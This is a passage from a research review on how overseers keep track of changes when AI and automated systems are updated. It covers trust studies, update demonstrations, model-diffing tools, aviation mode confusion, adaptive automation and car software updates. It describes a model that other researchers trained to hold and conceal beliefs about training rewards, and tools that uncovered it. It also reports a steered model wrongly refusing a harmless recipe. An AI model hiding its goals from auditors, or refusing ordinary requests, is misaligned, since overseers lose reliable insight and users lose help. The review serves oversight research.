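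In their reanalysis of August 2026, Biswas and colleagues show that "half as far" is an average of two very different responses. Besides the 67.3% of trials in which the rating didn't change, it moved by less than five points in another 9%. When it did change, it moved on average about 95% as far as the ideal learner's would have. This doesn't mean that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because selecting only the trials in which a rating moved leaves out those in which people learned something but too little to report.

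The researchers warn that, for the same reason, an unchanged rating need not mean an unchanged belief. If the overseer with 100 trials behind her reports her estimate to the nearest 5%, she will keep answering "90%" for about nine trials after the drop, even though she is updating exactly as the formula prescribes. The people in the experiment had less experience, so each result should have moved them further. If a starting belief is worth ten trials, as the researchers assumed where they couldn't estimate it, an average result should have shifted the rating by two to four points. Rounding to the nearest ten could often hide a shift that small. Fatigue could also hide it, since each person had to give 30 ratings.

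Some people never changed their rating within any task. They had seen results as surprising as everyone else's, and their ratings started about as far from the truth, roughly 30 points off. By the end of a task they were still about 30 points off, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21. This suggests that some of them weren't learning, but it isn't proof, because someone who had stopped bothering with the slider would produce the same numbers.

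### Trust can change without reliance changing

Conversely, people may report a change in trust but go on using the AI as before. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous and, in a second experiment, whether borrowers would default on a loan. An AI gave a prediction for each case, and the screen highlighted the two features that had contributed most to it. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update to the AI. Everyone in the same experiment then saw the same predictions for the next 15 cases, but the highlighted features differed among three groups. They followed the old pattern for one group, about half were new for another, and nearly all were new for the third.

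People could tell that the explanations had changed, especially those who had learned the old pattern well enough to answer three questions about it. With mushrooms, which few of them knew much about, the change had no reliable effect on their trust. With loans, the effect depended on whether the new explanations made sense to them. People reported more trust in the AI and more satisfaction with it when the highlighted features changed from the borrower's home state and various calendar months to income, credit score and loan size, and less of both when the change went the other way. The effect on trust was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the margins of error just included zero, but the effect was about twice as large among people who had learned the old pattern.

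In both experiments, the new explanations didn't reliably affect how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI. That wasn't necessarily a mistake on people's part, since the AI's predictions were identical across the groups and nobody learned which ones were right. The result therefore doesn't show that people would keep relying on an AI that had got worse. It does mean that a developer who surveys users after an update could find that their trust has risen or fallen without any change in how they use the system.

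Mohanty and colleagues cite Wang and Yin's study as evidence that people can detect an update when an AI explains its predictions. But Wang and Yin had told participants about the update and asked specifically whether the AI now used different features, so participants may have noticed because they knew what to look for.

Noticing a change can also mislead people. The more different the explanations seemed, the more accurate people thought the new version was, although they had no results to judge it by. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements, since companies usually present new versions of products that way. An overseer with that expectation might trust a system more when it behaves oddly after an update. Wang and Yin suggest that developers highlight the parts of an explanation that have changed and say why, but they didn't test whether this helps.

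## An experiment on showing people what an update changed

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (October 2025), Matan Solomon, Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat tested a version of Wang and Yin's suggestion. They had people correct a simple game-playing agent, updated it, and showed the old and new versions playing side by side. How well people judged the update depended on which situation they watched.

The agent moved around a grid, picking up coloured balls on its way to a goal. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and marked the moves she would have made differently. The system then offered a new policy from a set of six that the researchers had trained in advance, each with different priorities, such as a stronger or weaker aversion to lava. From those close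 to the current policy, it picked the one that agreed most often with her corrections so far. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

The analysis covers 280 people in four groups. One group of 69 got only a notice of each update. The others watched both versions play and chose which to keep. Of these, 62 watched them play on the board they had just corrected, 76 on a random board, and 73 on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

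When an update lowered the agent's average score across 18 varied boards, the people who saw the largest difference chose correctly most often, but even they kept the better, older version only 72.7% of the time. Those who saw their own board again kept it 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates.

The familiar board was better for the narrower purpose of showing people that an update had helped on the board they had corrected. In those cases, participants who saw that board chose the new version 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference. This is unsurprising, since the familiar board decided the right answer. The equivalent for the doctor would be to rerun the new predictor on the patients she had complained about, but it might get all of them right and still have become worse for others.

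After five rounds, the agents of people who saw the largest difference averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for people who saw a random board and 8.11 for those who got only a notice. Comparing with the last group exaggerates the value of demonstrations, because people in it could not refuse updates, including the 35% that did not raise their agent's average score. No group could refuse updates without seeing a demonstration, so nobody knows how much of the 1.66-point gap came from having a choice. The comparison with the random board is cleaner, and the gap there was 0.75 points.

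People's satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they judged. Average ratings of the demonstrations were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for the random board, and these differences could be due to chance. On one item, people rated the same board clearly higher than the largest difference, 5.06 to 4.55, for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who chose between these two displays by surveying users could easily pick the one that led people to accept harmful updates.

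At the end, participants could earn a bonus from one more game and chose whether to play it themselves or let the agent play. Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. The other groups showed no such pattern. This suggests that the demonstrations helped people decide when to rely on the agent as well as which version to keep. People who had seen the largest differences also let the agent play more often than the other groups did, but only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant.

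The published test values for people's choices are too large for a comparison of 62 people with 73, so the researchers must have counted each choice separately, even though each person made up to five. That makes small differences look more certain than they are. The 31-point gap on harmful updates would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test.

The updates were also unusually easy to show. Each of the six policies had its own consistent priorities, so a single game could reveal a lot about it, whereas a real update may change many small things at once. The researchers could find the most revealing board only because they knew what every ball was worth. A hospital could do something similar with past patients because it has their outcomes on record. For work with no agreed measure of success, a developer would need another way to choose examples.

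Showing people the largest difference can also mislead them. Suppose an update gains one point on 17 boards and loses six on the eighteenth. The update raises the average by 0.6 points. A sensible viewer would still reject it, because the demonstration shows only the loss. This was probably uncommon in the experiment, since people who saw the largest difference also did slightly better than the same-board group on updates that raised the average.

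### Finding the situations where two policies disagree

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, had already described a way of choosing demonstrations that doesn't need an agreed score. Their program runs one agent through a game and checks at every step which move a second agent would make. Where the moves differ, it lets the second agent take over for a few steps, records what happens, and returns to the point of disagreement. After ten games it swaps the agents' roles and repeats the process, because the agent playing the main game determines which situations come up.

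This can produce far too many disagreements to watch, and some hardly matter. For example, a car may reach the same place whether it overtakes on the left or the right. The program therefore ranks the disagreements by where they lead. Each agent has its own estimate of how good a situation is, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the first agent ends up in situation s₁ and the second in s₂, the importance of the disagreement is

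I = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|, where V(s) = V₁(s) + V₂(s)

is the sum of the two agents' estimates. The finished summary consists of the five highest-ranked clips that don't overlap too much.

The formula can miss a disagreement when each agent rates its own choice higher. Suppose one agent steers a frog onto a log and the other steers it into the road. If the first agent's estimates are 0.8 for the log and 0.2 for the road, and the second's are 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5 and the disagreement scores 1.0. But if each agent estimates 0.9 for its own choice and 0.4 for the other's, both totals are 1.3 and the score is zero. An update that trained an agent to value the wrong thing could cause this kind of disagreement, and the summary would leave it out.

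In the first of two experiments, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and picked the better player. Some saw the disagreement clips, and the rest saw highlights that an older method had selected for each agent separately. People who saw the disagreement clips chose correctly significantly more often in all three pairings. The separate highlights sometimes misled people about the strongest agent, which scored about twice as much as the others. Some viewers called it indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

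The second experiment, with 45 people, had less clear results. Participants judged which traits, such as keeping a distance from other cars, were stronger in one simulated driver than in another. The disagreement clips helped with one pair of drivers but not with the other. Neither confidence nor satisfaction differed significantly between the two kinds of summary in either experiment. Amitai and Amir also compared agents they had trained separately, whereas successive versions of one agent may differ in fewer and less obvious ways.

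### Allowing only updates that are easy to explain

A developer could instead limit the update itself. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to search for the best new policy whose differences from the old one fit into a short explanation. In the paper's example, a fitness app might tell a user who mostly does cardio that lifting weights afterwards, instead of stretching, will improve fat loss. That is shorter than a description of the whole new routine, most of which she already follows.

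To write such an explanation, their program first finds the situations where the old and new policies act differently and end up in different places. It groups these into regions that simple rules can describe, then estimates how the change affects the outcomes the user cares about. If the data aren't enough to tell whether an outcome gets better or worse, the explanation lists the effect as unknown.

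To keep the explanation short, the developer sets a budget, κ. The program then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward for which

E[number of steps where the new policy departs from the old] ≤ κ.

In one test, an agent crossed a small map, and the user wanted it to stay within a certain strip. The best policy without a budget collected the most reward, but it took three changes to explain: north instead of east in one region, then east instead of south in two others. With a budget of two, the agent collected less reward but spent more time in the strip, and Yao and colleagues point out that some users might prefer that.

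Every departure counts against the budget, including one that corrects a mistake, whereas the penalty that Bansal and colleagues added to training applied only where the old model had been right. The budget also limits how often the policy departs from the old one, which isn't quite the same as limiting the explanation's length. A change in a situation that comes up in one run out of a hundred counts as only a hundredth of a departure, so a budget of one could allow a hundred such changes, all in situations where an overseer has little experience. A complete explanation would have to list every one.

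Yao and colleagues tested the method on two toy problems, without users. An experiment from the same year gives some reason to doubt that people find explanations of this kind easier. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had people memorize how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She moves up in one half and down in the other, and doesn't move if something is in the way. The participants then predicted a second player's moves from a diagram of yes-or-no questions. Some diagrams gave all of his moves, while others gave only those that differed from Alice's and marked the rest "same as Alice".

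The analysis included 51 people. They answered faster with the complete diagram than with the "same as Alice" diagram when both were long and when the complete one was shorter. When the "same as Alice" diagram was about half as long as the complete one, it at best matched it for speed. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any of the comparisons. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, even though nearly everyone could remember it.

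But the longest diagram had only ten possible endings, so a complete description was always short enough to use. A coding agent's full policy wouldn't fit on one screen, so an explanation that lists only the changes may be the only practical kind. The doctor also has a year's experience with her old predictor, while the participants had only just met Alice. But that experience has given her a feel for when to trust the predictor, and a feel may be harder to combine with a list of exceptions than a rule she knows by heart would be.

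### Describing in words how language models differ

A developer can't list everything that people might ask a language model, and often has no score for the answers. Several research groups have therefore built tools that search many outputs for differences nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. Both first give two models the same 1,000 requests from real chatbot conversations.

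In the first method, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs. Software groups similar notes, and a language model condenses each group into a statement, such as "one version uses more tables." In the second method, another language model reads the answers, and a tool called a *sparse autoencoder* splits that model's internal activity into separate features. A language model then writes statements based on the features that are active more often for one version's answers.

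The researchers tested the statements on 500 new requests, using an AI judge that wasn't told which version each statement was about. A statement's *frequency* is the share of requests where the judge found that it applied. Its *accuracy* is the share of those requests where the behaviour was stronger in the predicted version, so guessing would score 50%.

One test compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented, and the researchers confirmed two by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. These are some of the statements the methods produced:

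| Statement | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The preview uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The stable version prefers continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% |
| The preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% |
| The preview uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The statement in the bottom row has many exceptions. The judge found the preview's answer more clearly structured on about 61% of requests and the stable version's on about 26%. Even so, that statement was more accurate than the average for its method. Across all statements about this pair, average accuracy was 63.4% for the first method and 72.3% for the second. On models that researchers had deliberately altered, both averaged more than 87%. The tools were therefore least reliable on the only pair in the study that resembled an ordinary product update.

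The two methods were better at finding a serious change when it was large. After researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, both methods reported that it gave harmful advice. The first method's statement was right every time it applied, though it applied to only 3.4% of requests. That method also detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens (pieces of text) to 68.

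Both methods missed a subtler change. Researchers had trained another model to assume that its user was a woman, and the assumption showed when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 requests were likely to bring it out, and even on those, the altered model didn't make the assumption significantly more often than the original. A developer who suspected such a change could write better requests, but the methods are largely meant to find changes that developers don't expect. Kempf and colleagues say they can measure how often a statement is wrong but not how many real differences the methods miss.

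A model's scores for possible next tokens can reveal changes that don't show in its answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run an old and a new version of a model over the same ordinary web text. At each position, they take the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the old version to the new, and they count which tokens appear in these lists most often. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text unrelated to food.

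The experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to hide them. For example, it believed that recipes score better when they include chocolate. One pass over ordinary text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate". Spanish or multilingual text revealed another belief, about colour words in Spanish answers, and a set of mathematics problems revealed one about probabilities.

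But Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "iron", "copper" and "atomic" would still have to work out that the model thought it should quote atomic numbers. The method also needs the scores, which a developer has but a customer of a commercial model usually doesn't.

Other tools compare the models' internal activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, sort features into those that two models share and those that only one has. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they unexpectedly found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

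However, most of the features that the tool marked as belonging to only one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied. When the researchers trained the tool three times with different random seeds, a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama appeared in only two of the runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the tool for a first screening and then testing each finding separately. They compared models from different companies, and report that the method can perform poorly when one model is a further-trained version of the other, as many updates are.

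Further training can also change how a model represents something it already represented, which can make an old feature look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns against reading too much into a feature that turns up only in the new version. If that feature is one for confessing past faults, for example, finding it doesn't prove that the new version uses it or that the old one couldn't confess. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a more direct approach. It takes a tool trained to put one model's internal activity into words and uses it to describe the difference between that model and its successor.

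An overseer mostly needs to know where the new version is wrong, and a list of differences may not tell her. Kempf and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore whether answers were correct unless the statement was about correctness. *BehaviorBox* (2025) comes closer by finding and labelling kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. *Alteron* (2026) looks directly for errors in programs that classify text. It makes predefined changes to labelled examples and compares how successive versions respond. Across three updates, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 of those regressions were serious enough to block a release. But it tests only the kinds of changes to examples that someone has thought to include.

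For agents, *Hodoscope* (2026) groups similar actions and picks out those that are unusually common in one model. Many are legitimate differences in strategy, so people must decide which are a problem. In the gridworld, people got this kind of judgement wrong unless they saw the right example. To evaluate the language-model tools, Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how interesting the statements were, and Kocher and colleagues gave their word lists to an AI auditor, which identified what a model had been trained on better than it did with a rival method's lists. Neither study measured whether people who read the output got better at predicting the new version's mistakes.

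## Pilots and drivers supervising automation that changes

Long before people had to adapt to new versions of language models, pilots were supervising automation whose behaviour changes. An aircraft's automation has several *modes*, settings that change how it responds to the same input, and it can switch between them in flight. The manual lists every mode, but the automation's behaviour still surprises pilots.

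*Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes the system is in one state while it is in another. A likely case is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 into a mountain near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the other mode the same two digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, a descent about four times as steep.

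Pilots can also know which mode the automation is in and still misjudge what it will do. In 1994, the automation of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya went into the mode for abandoning a landing. The captain noticed and told the first officer, who kept pushing the nose down to land while the autopilot adjusted the tail to climb. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. Airbus had already issued a modification that would have made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed against it, but the airline hadn't installed it yet. A clearer mode display might have prevented the Strasbourg crash, but probably not this one.

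The journalist David Learmount describes a study of highly automated flight decks by a team co-chaired by Kathy Abbott of NASA. The team, which cited the Nagoya crash, found considerable evidence that pilots often had a poor understanding of what the automation did. Most pilots said they learned it mainly on the job and needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.

### Who decides when the machine takes over

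Most automation keeps a task until somebody switches it off. *Adaptive automation* shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, and the machine decides when. In *adaptable automation*, the person decides. (Usage varies. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, calls a system adaptive when pilot and machine share control over the shift.)

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a trade-off in whether the machine or its operator controls when the automation changes. The operator may find automatic changes unpredictable, but making the changes herself gives her an extra job, often when she is already busy. They cite an experiment in which military air traffic controllers used a program to help plan aircraft descents. Pupil and heart-rate measurements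 indicated a lower workload when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time.

Either arrangement gives the operator more states to keep track of. Prinzel reproduces a well-known ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. If each of five tasks could be at any of the ten levels, there would be 100,000 combinations. Real systems use far fewer, but even four combinations can cause problems. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report experiments in which people supervised several simulated drones. When new targets came in, participants first assigned them to drones and then changed the drones' routes. Each step had either a little automation or a lot. People finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, similar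 levels again improved performance on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode errors, in which people acted on a false belief about how the automation was set up.

### Ten minutes of manual control

People who watch a machine do a job tend to get worse at noticing when it fails. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether giving them the job back for a while helps. This is often called a *manual-control interval*. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while the computer monitored the engines for faults. The computer sometimes missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to catch.

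The experiment ran for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over monitoring the engines from the computer for ten minutes. Another group did so only if they had been poor at detecting the computer's failures. The computer monitored the engines throughout for everyone else. All the groups missed most of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After those ten minutes, people who had monitored the engines by hand caught significantly more failures than those who had not.

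*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collected early results from this line of research for the US Navy. They include an experiment with the same design on 18 non-pilots, and companion studies that provide the figures for manual monitoring and for eight experienced pilots.

| Who was watching, and when | Engine faults caught |
|---|---|
| Non-pilots, by hand | Over 75% |
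| Non-pilots, first 40 minutes with the computer | About 35% |
| Non-pilots, with the computer again after ten minutes by hand | About 62% |
| Non-pilots with no manual interval, just after the others had theirs | Roughly 30% |
| Pilots, by hand | About 70% |
| Pilots, with the computer throughout | About 55% |

The benefit was large, but it faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, participants took manual control twice, and their detection stayed better than it had been before the first manual interval. The researchers took this to mean that repeated intervals might keep people alert indefinitely, although the experiment lasted only two hours. Pilots also did better after a manual interval than pilots who never had one.

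Timing the manual interval by each person's performance worked about as well as giving it to everyone, possibly because the two groups had almost the same experience. People had to catch 57% of faults to avoid the interval, and they were catching about 35%, so most of them probably had to do the job by hand anyway.

In another experiment in the Navy collection, short periods of automation did no visible harm to manual skill. The 24 participants alternated between ten minutes of doing three tasks manually and ten minutes in which the computer did one of them. They did the other two tasks better while the computer did the third. When they took the third task back, their performance was on average 3.75% better than before they had handed it over, a difference that could be due to chance.

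*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with 30 people, also found a benefit from keeping people involved. While the automation worked, participants performed best when it carried out their decisions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well.

The manual-control experiments are good evidence that doing a job by hand can restore a bored overseer's vigilance. People caught more engine faults after the interval of manual control, presumably because they were paying more attention or had just practised. But they already knew what an engine fault looked like, and the computer didn't acquire new kinds of errors, so the experiments didn't test whether manual work helps an overseer discover that the automation has begun to fail somewhere new. The doctor with the replaced predictor needs that kind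 of help.

Changes in reliability can even help people pay attention. Morrison's collection also describes an experiment in which the engine-monitoring computer was steadily reliable, steadily unreliable, or varied between the two. People caught more of its failures when its reliability varied than when it was steady, even if it was steadily unreliable. Perhaps an overseer who regularly sees a system get better and worse learns to keep checking. If so, a long stretch of steady performance before an update may leave her especially unprepared for it.

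### Switches that people choose and switches that happen to them

Adaptive automation, in which the machine decides when to switch control, is difficult to compare with adaptable automation, in which the person decides, because the timing and number of switches may differ. To match them, one experiment in the Navy collection paired participants, and the machine took over the steering from one person at the times the other had chosen to hand it over. In 20-minute sessions, people handed over the steering between three and ten times, for two minutes each time.

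In the preliminary analysis, automation slightly lowered overall performance in both arrangements, but less when people chose the switches themselves. People did worse with more switches. The researchers also tried letting people veto a return to manual monitoring, but had found no clear advantage by the time of the report.

Ruff and Calhoun's comparison fits the trade-off fairly well. When people could choose the automation setting for an image-analysis task, they did slightly better on a separate test of how well they noticed changes, perhaps because choosing kept them involved, but they took slightly longer to analyze the images. Highly extraverted people tended to pick the setting in which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people preferred one in which it needed their consent.

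An operator who can ask for help may also fail to ask when she needs it most. In another study in Morrison's collection, eight students worked at a simulated control task for 100 minutes and could hand over the steering to automation during two 20-minute periods. In the first period, those who were managing their fuel worst used the automation more. By the second, the average fuel error had risen from 522 to 1,178 gallons, and those doing worst seldom used it. The researchers blame fatigue, which is plausible because the participants also reported having less energy, but eight students are too few to confirm it.

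Letting a supervisor and a machine jointly decide how independently the machine works may be better than leaving the decision to the machine. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich found that teams of search robots performed better overall when the supervisor and the robots made this decision together than when the robots made it alone.

### Billings and Woods's objection

In 1994, Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, and David Woods warned against adaptive automation in aircraft. In Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's summary, the two argued that a truly adaptive system may be a problem because its user can't predict what it will do. Automation can leave an operator less aware of what is happening. If it also starts and stops by its own rules, she has to work out which tasks the automation is handling before she can judge whether the work is going well. This could increase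 the workload that the system was meant to reduce.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo agree that this is a risk, but describe an experiment whose results suggest otherwise. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering messages and watching a map for changes to its icons. Some identified the drone's targets by hand, and others got an automatic recognition aid partway through. For a third group, the aid came on only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. People noticed more changes with the aid than without it, and the most when it came on only for those who were struggling. They also had a better idea of the threat from enemy units. The researchers acknowledge that such results may not hold outside a simulator.

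The earlier Navy experiments barely test the objection. Participants had only a few simple states to follow and got a warning before the computer took back the engine monitoring. In the experiment with paired schedules, the researchers added warnings so that surprise wouldn't distort the comparison. The experiments showed that people can cope with announced switches between familiar states, but Billings and Woods were worried about switches that pilots can't anticipate.

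It isn't even clear that the automation has to respond to the operator's needs. Ruff and Calhoun report a test with 24 participants in which the automation's level followed performance for one group and changed with time for the other. Performance didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because any change made people more alert. But the test was small, and the group whose automation followed performance had more changes of level, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage.

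Frequent changes can do more harm than good. In the experiment reported in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, operators supervised several unmanned vehicles while the automation proposed new plans at three different rates. Rapid replanning could create so much work for operators that the whole system performed worse. Poor performance was associated with disagreement about when to accept the automation's proposals.

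The question remains open three decades after the warning. In a review of the field, Johnson (2025) still treats who can change the division of work, and when, as a central design choice. Johnson cites laboratory studies in which intermediate or adaptive automation worked better than either fully manual or fully automatic control. In their 2026 review of military systems, Richard and colleagues add that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at recovering when it fails. The time remote supervisors have to intervene is consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience.

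### What carries over to a system that learns

An adaptive autopilot moves among states that its designers have defined, so they can test each state, put its name on a display and teach pilots what it does. A learned policy can acquire behaviour that nobody has listed, so its developers can't put that behaviour on a display.

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military planning system that reorders priorities as a battle develops. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived, as it is meant to, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The commander sees the same change of plan either way. An indicator reading "automatic" would be correct in both cases, so it wouldn't help the commander tell them apart.

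Testing has the same difficulty. Testers work from samples, and they could usually divide a system's inputs into classes and assume that one example represented its class. But an agent that chooses its own tools and sources may act differently on two requests that look alike. In another of Richard and colleagues' examples, "reassigning a unit" can mean moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sampled only the harmless move would not learn how the agent handles the dangerous one.

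The evidence on vigilance probably carries over better, since it concerns people more than the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose that people who oversee AI agents should regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of a task and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its overseer catches them. They do not test these proposals together in an experiment, and a coding agent's overseer may need more than ten minutes to get back into practice.

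Practising by hand would refresh the doctor's own judgement about which patients will return to hospital, but it wouldn't by itself teach her anything about the new predictor. To learn about the predictor, she could follow another of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions and write down her decision before seeing the recommendation. If she and the predictor began to disagree much more often about elderly patients, she would have a reason to investigate weeks before she knew those patients' outcomes. She would still need the outcomes to find out which was right, and she couldn't detect mistakes they both made by comparing their decisions.

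Planted errors have a similar limit. They can reveal that an overseer has stopped checking, but they only include errors that someone has already thought of. An overseer might catch every known type of error and still miss a type that appeared with last week's update.

Richard and colleagues think operators' mental models can still be useful for such systems, but that they need continuous updating and support from the system itself, rather than a single course of training. That is hard to achieve if pilots need a year to become competent with modes that the manual already lists.

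### Cars that change overnight

Drivers usually get much less training than pilots, and many now own cars whose makers can change the software over the internet. These *over-the-air updates* can change basic properties of a car, such as its braking distance. In May 2018, the magazine Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 took 152 feet on average to stop from 60 miles an hour, seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. Tesla then sent updated anti-lock brake software to customers' cars. By the end of the month, Consumer Reports had retested the car and measured 133 feet.

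The magazine's first stop before the update had also been about 130 feet, close to Tesla's own figure, but later stops were much longer, even after the brakes had cooled overnight. Owners were unlikely to notice this, because people rarely brake as hard as they can from 60 miles an hour. An owner who missed the update would only have thought the brakes were worse than they were, but an update that lengthened the stopping distance would be just as hard to notice and much more dangerous.

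Drivers have more to relearn when driver-assistance software changes, because they have to judge when to take over. In October 2021, Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that caused false collision warnings and, in some cars, unexpected braking. Customers began reporting the problem within hours. Tesla quickly returned cars to the previous version and later recalled nearly 12,000 of them, again fixing the fault over the air. Tesla hadn't found the fault before the release, so release notes couldn't have warned drivers about it. Like the users of Claude Code, drivers had to discover the change for themselves, but they had to do so while driving.

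Most research on how drivers understand automation concerns systems that stay the same. A partial exception is *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), a diary study in which Mica Endsley, a specialist in how operators keep track of what is going on, recorded her own experience with a Tesla Model S over six months. She reported problems with training, forming a mental model and mode confusion, even though she was an expert and was deliberately watching for them. A study of one driver can't show how common these problems are.

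In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (2013), Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems gave 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The participants then used the system in a simulator three times over six weeks. With experience, the other groups' mental models moved towards that of the group given the correct description. But people whose description had left out problems steadily lost trust in the system as they encountered those problems. An update can make an old manual incomplete in the same way. Drivers may eventually correct their beliefs, but only by running into the problems on the road.

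### Update notices and what drivers remember

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in 2021, sets rules for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, which don't include the United States. The European Union has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

A manufacturer must have a *software update management system*, a set of documented procedures for deciding which vehicles an update suits, whether it is safe and whether it affects anything the authorities have approved. If an update does affect the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority before releasing it. (Medical regulators have a different arrangement for approving some changes in advance.)

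The regulation also provides for software identification numbers, known as RXSWINs. Each number identifies the software relevant to a particular set of approval rules, such as those for braking or steering. The manufacturer must change the number when a software change requires a new or extended approval, so an inspector can read it through the car's electronic interface to check that the car is running approved software. The number is much less useful to a driver, because it would stay the same if an update altered when the car brakes or changes lane but didn't require a new or extended approval.

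Drivers are supposed to learn about changes from notices. Before an update, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long it will take, which functions won't work during it and how to carry it out safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what changed and whether the manual has changed.

These duties cover informing the driver, which addresses only part of mental-model lag. The regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to check that the driver has read the notice or can predict what the car will now do. A notice could probably comply by announcing "improved lane keeping" without mentioning the roads where lane keeping had got worse, and it needn't include a demonstration like those that helped people judge updates in the gridworld. A car may also have several drivers, and the person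 who installs an update may not be the next one to drive.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato and colleagues had 15 drivers use adaptive cruise control on real roads ten times over two months. The drivers' trust and their sense of having learned the system levelled off after about five drives, or three and a half hours. But limitations they had read about and never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. So counting how many people open a notice wouldn't settle whether it works, because they may forget what it said.

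The study was about initial instructions, but there is no obvious reason why drivers would remember update notices better. If an update made a car worse at detecting lane markings in heavy rain, a driver who read the notice during a dry summer might well have forgotten it by the first autumn storm.

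## Recommender systems that are updated continually

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or advertisements to show each person. Many recommenders learn from their users all day, so their owners have more trouble listing what changed than a carmaker that sends out new software. Users also oversee the system in a small way when they hide posts, press "not interested" and follow or drop accounts. To do this sensibly, they need some idea of how the system will respond.

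*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Engineers first train a model on stored records, then continue training it after it is deployed. When someone clicks on or likes an item, the system matches the action with the information it had when it recommended the item to make a training example. People may take days to decide on a purchase, so the system keeps that information on disk in the meantime. Training machines update their copy of the model and regularly send the new values to the machines that serve users.

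These models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes. Most of that space holds *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent individual users, videos and other items. Only a small fraction change in any minute, so Monolith copies just those. In Liu and colleagues' example, 100,000 changed embeddings come to about 400 megabytes a minute. The rest of the model's weights change more slowly, and Monolith copies them once a day, at a quiet hour such as midnight.

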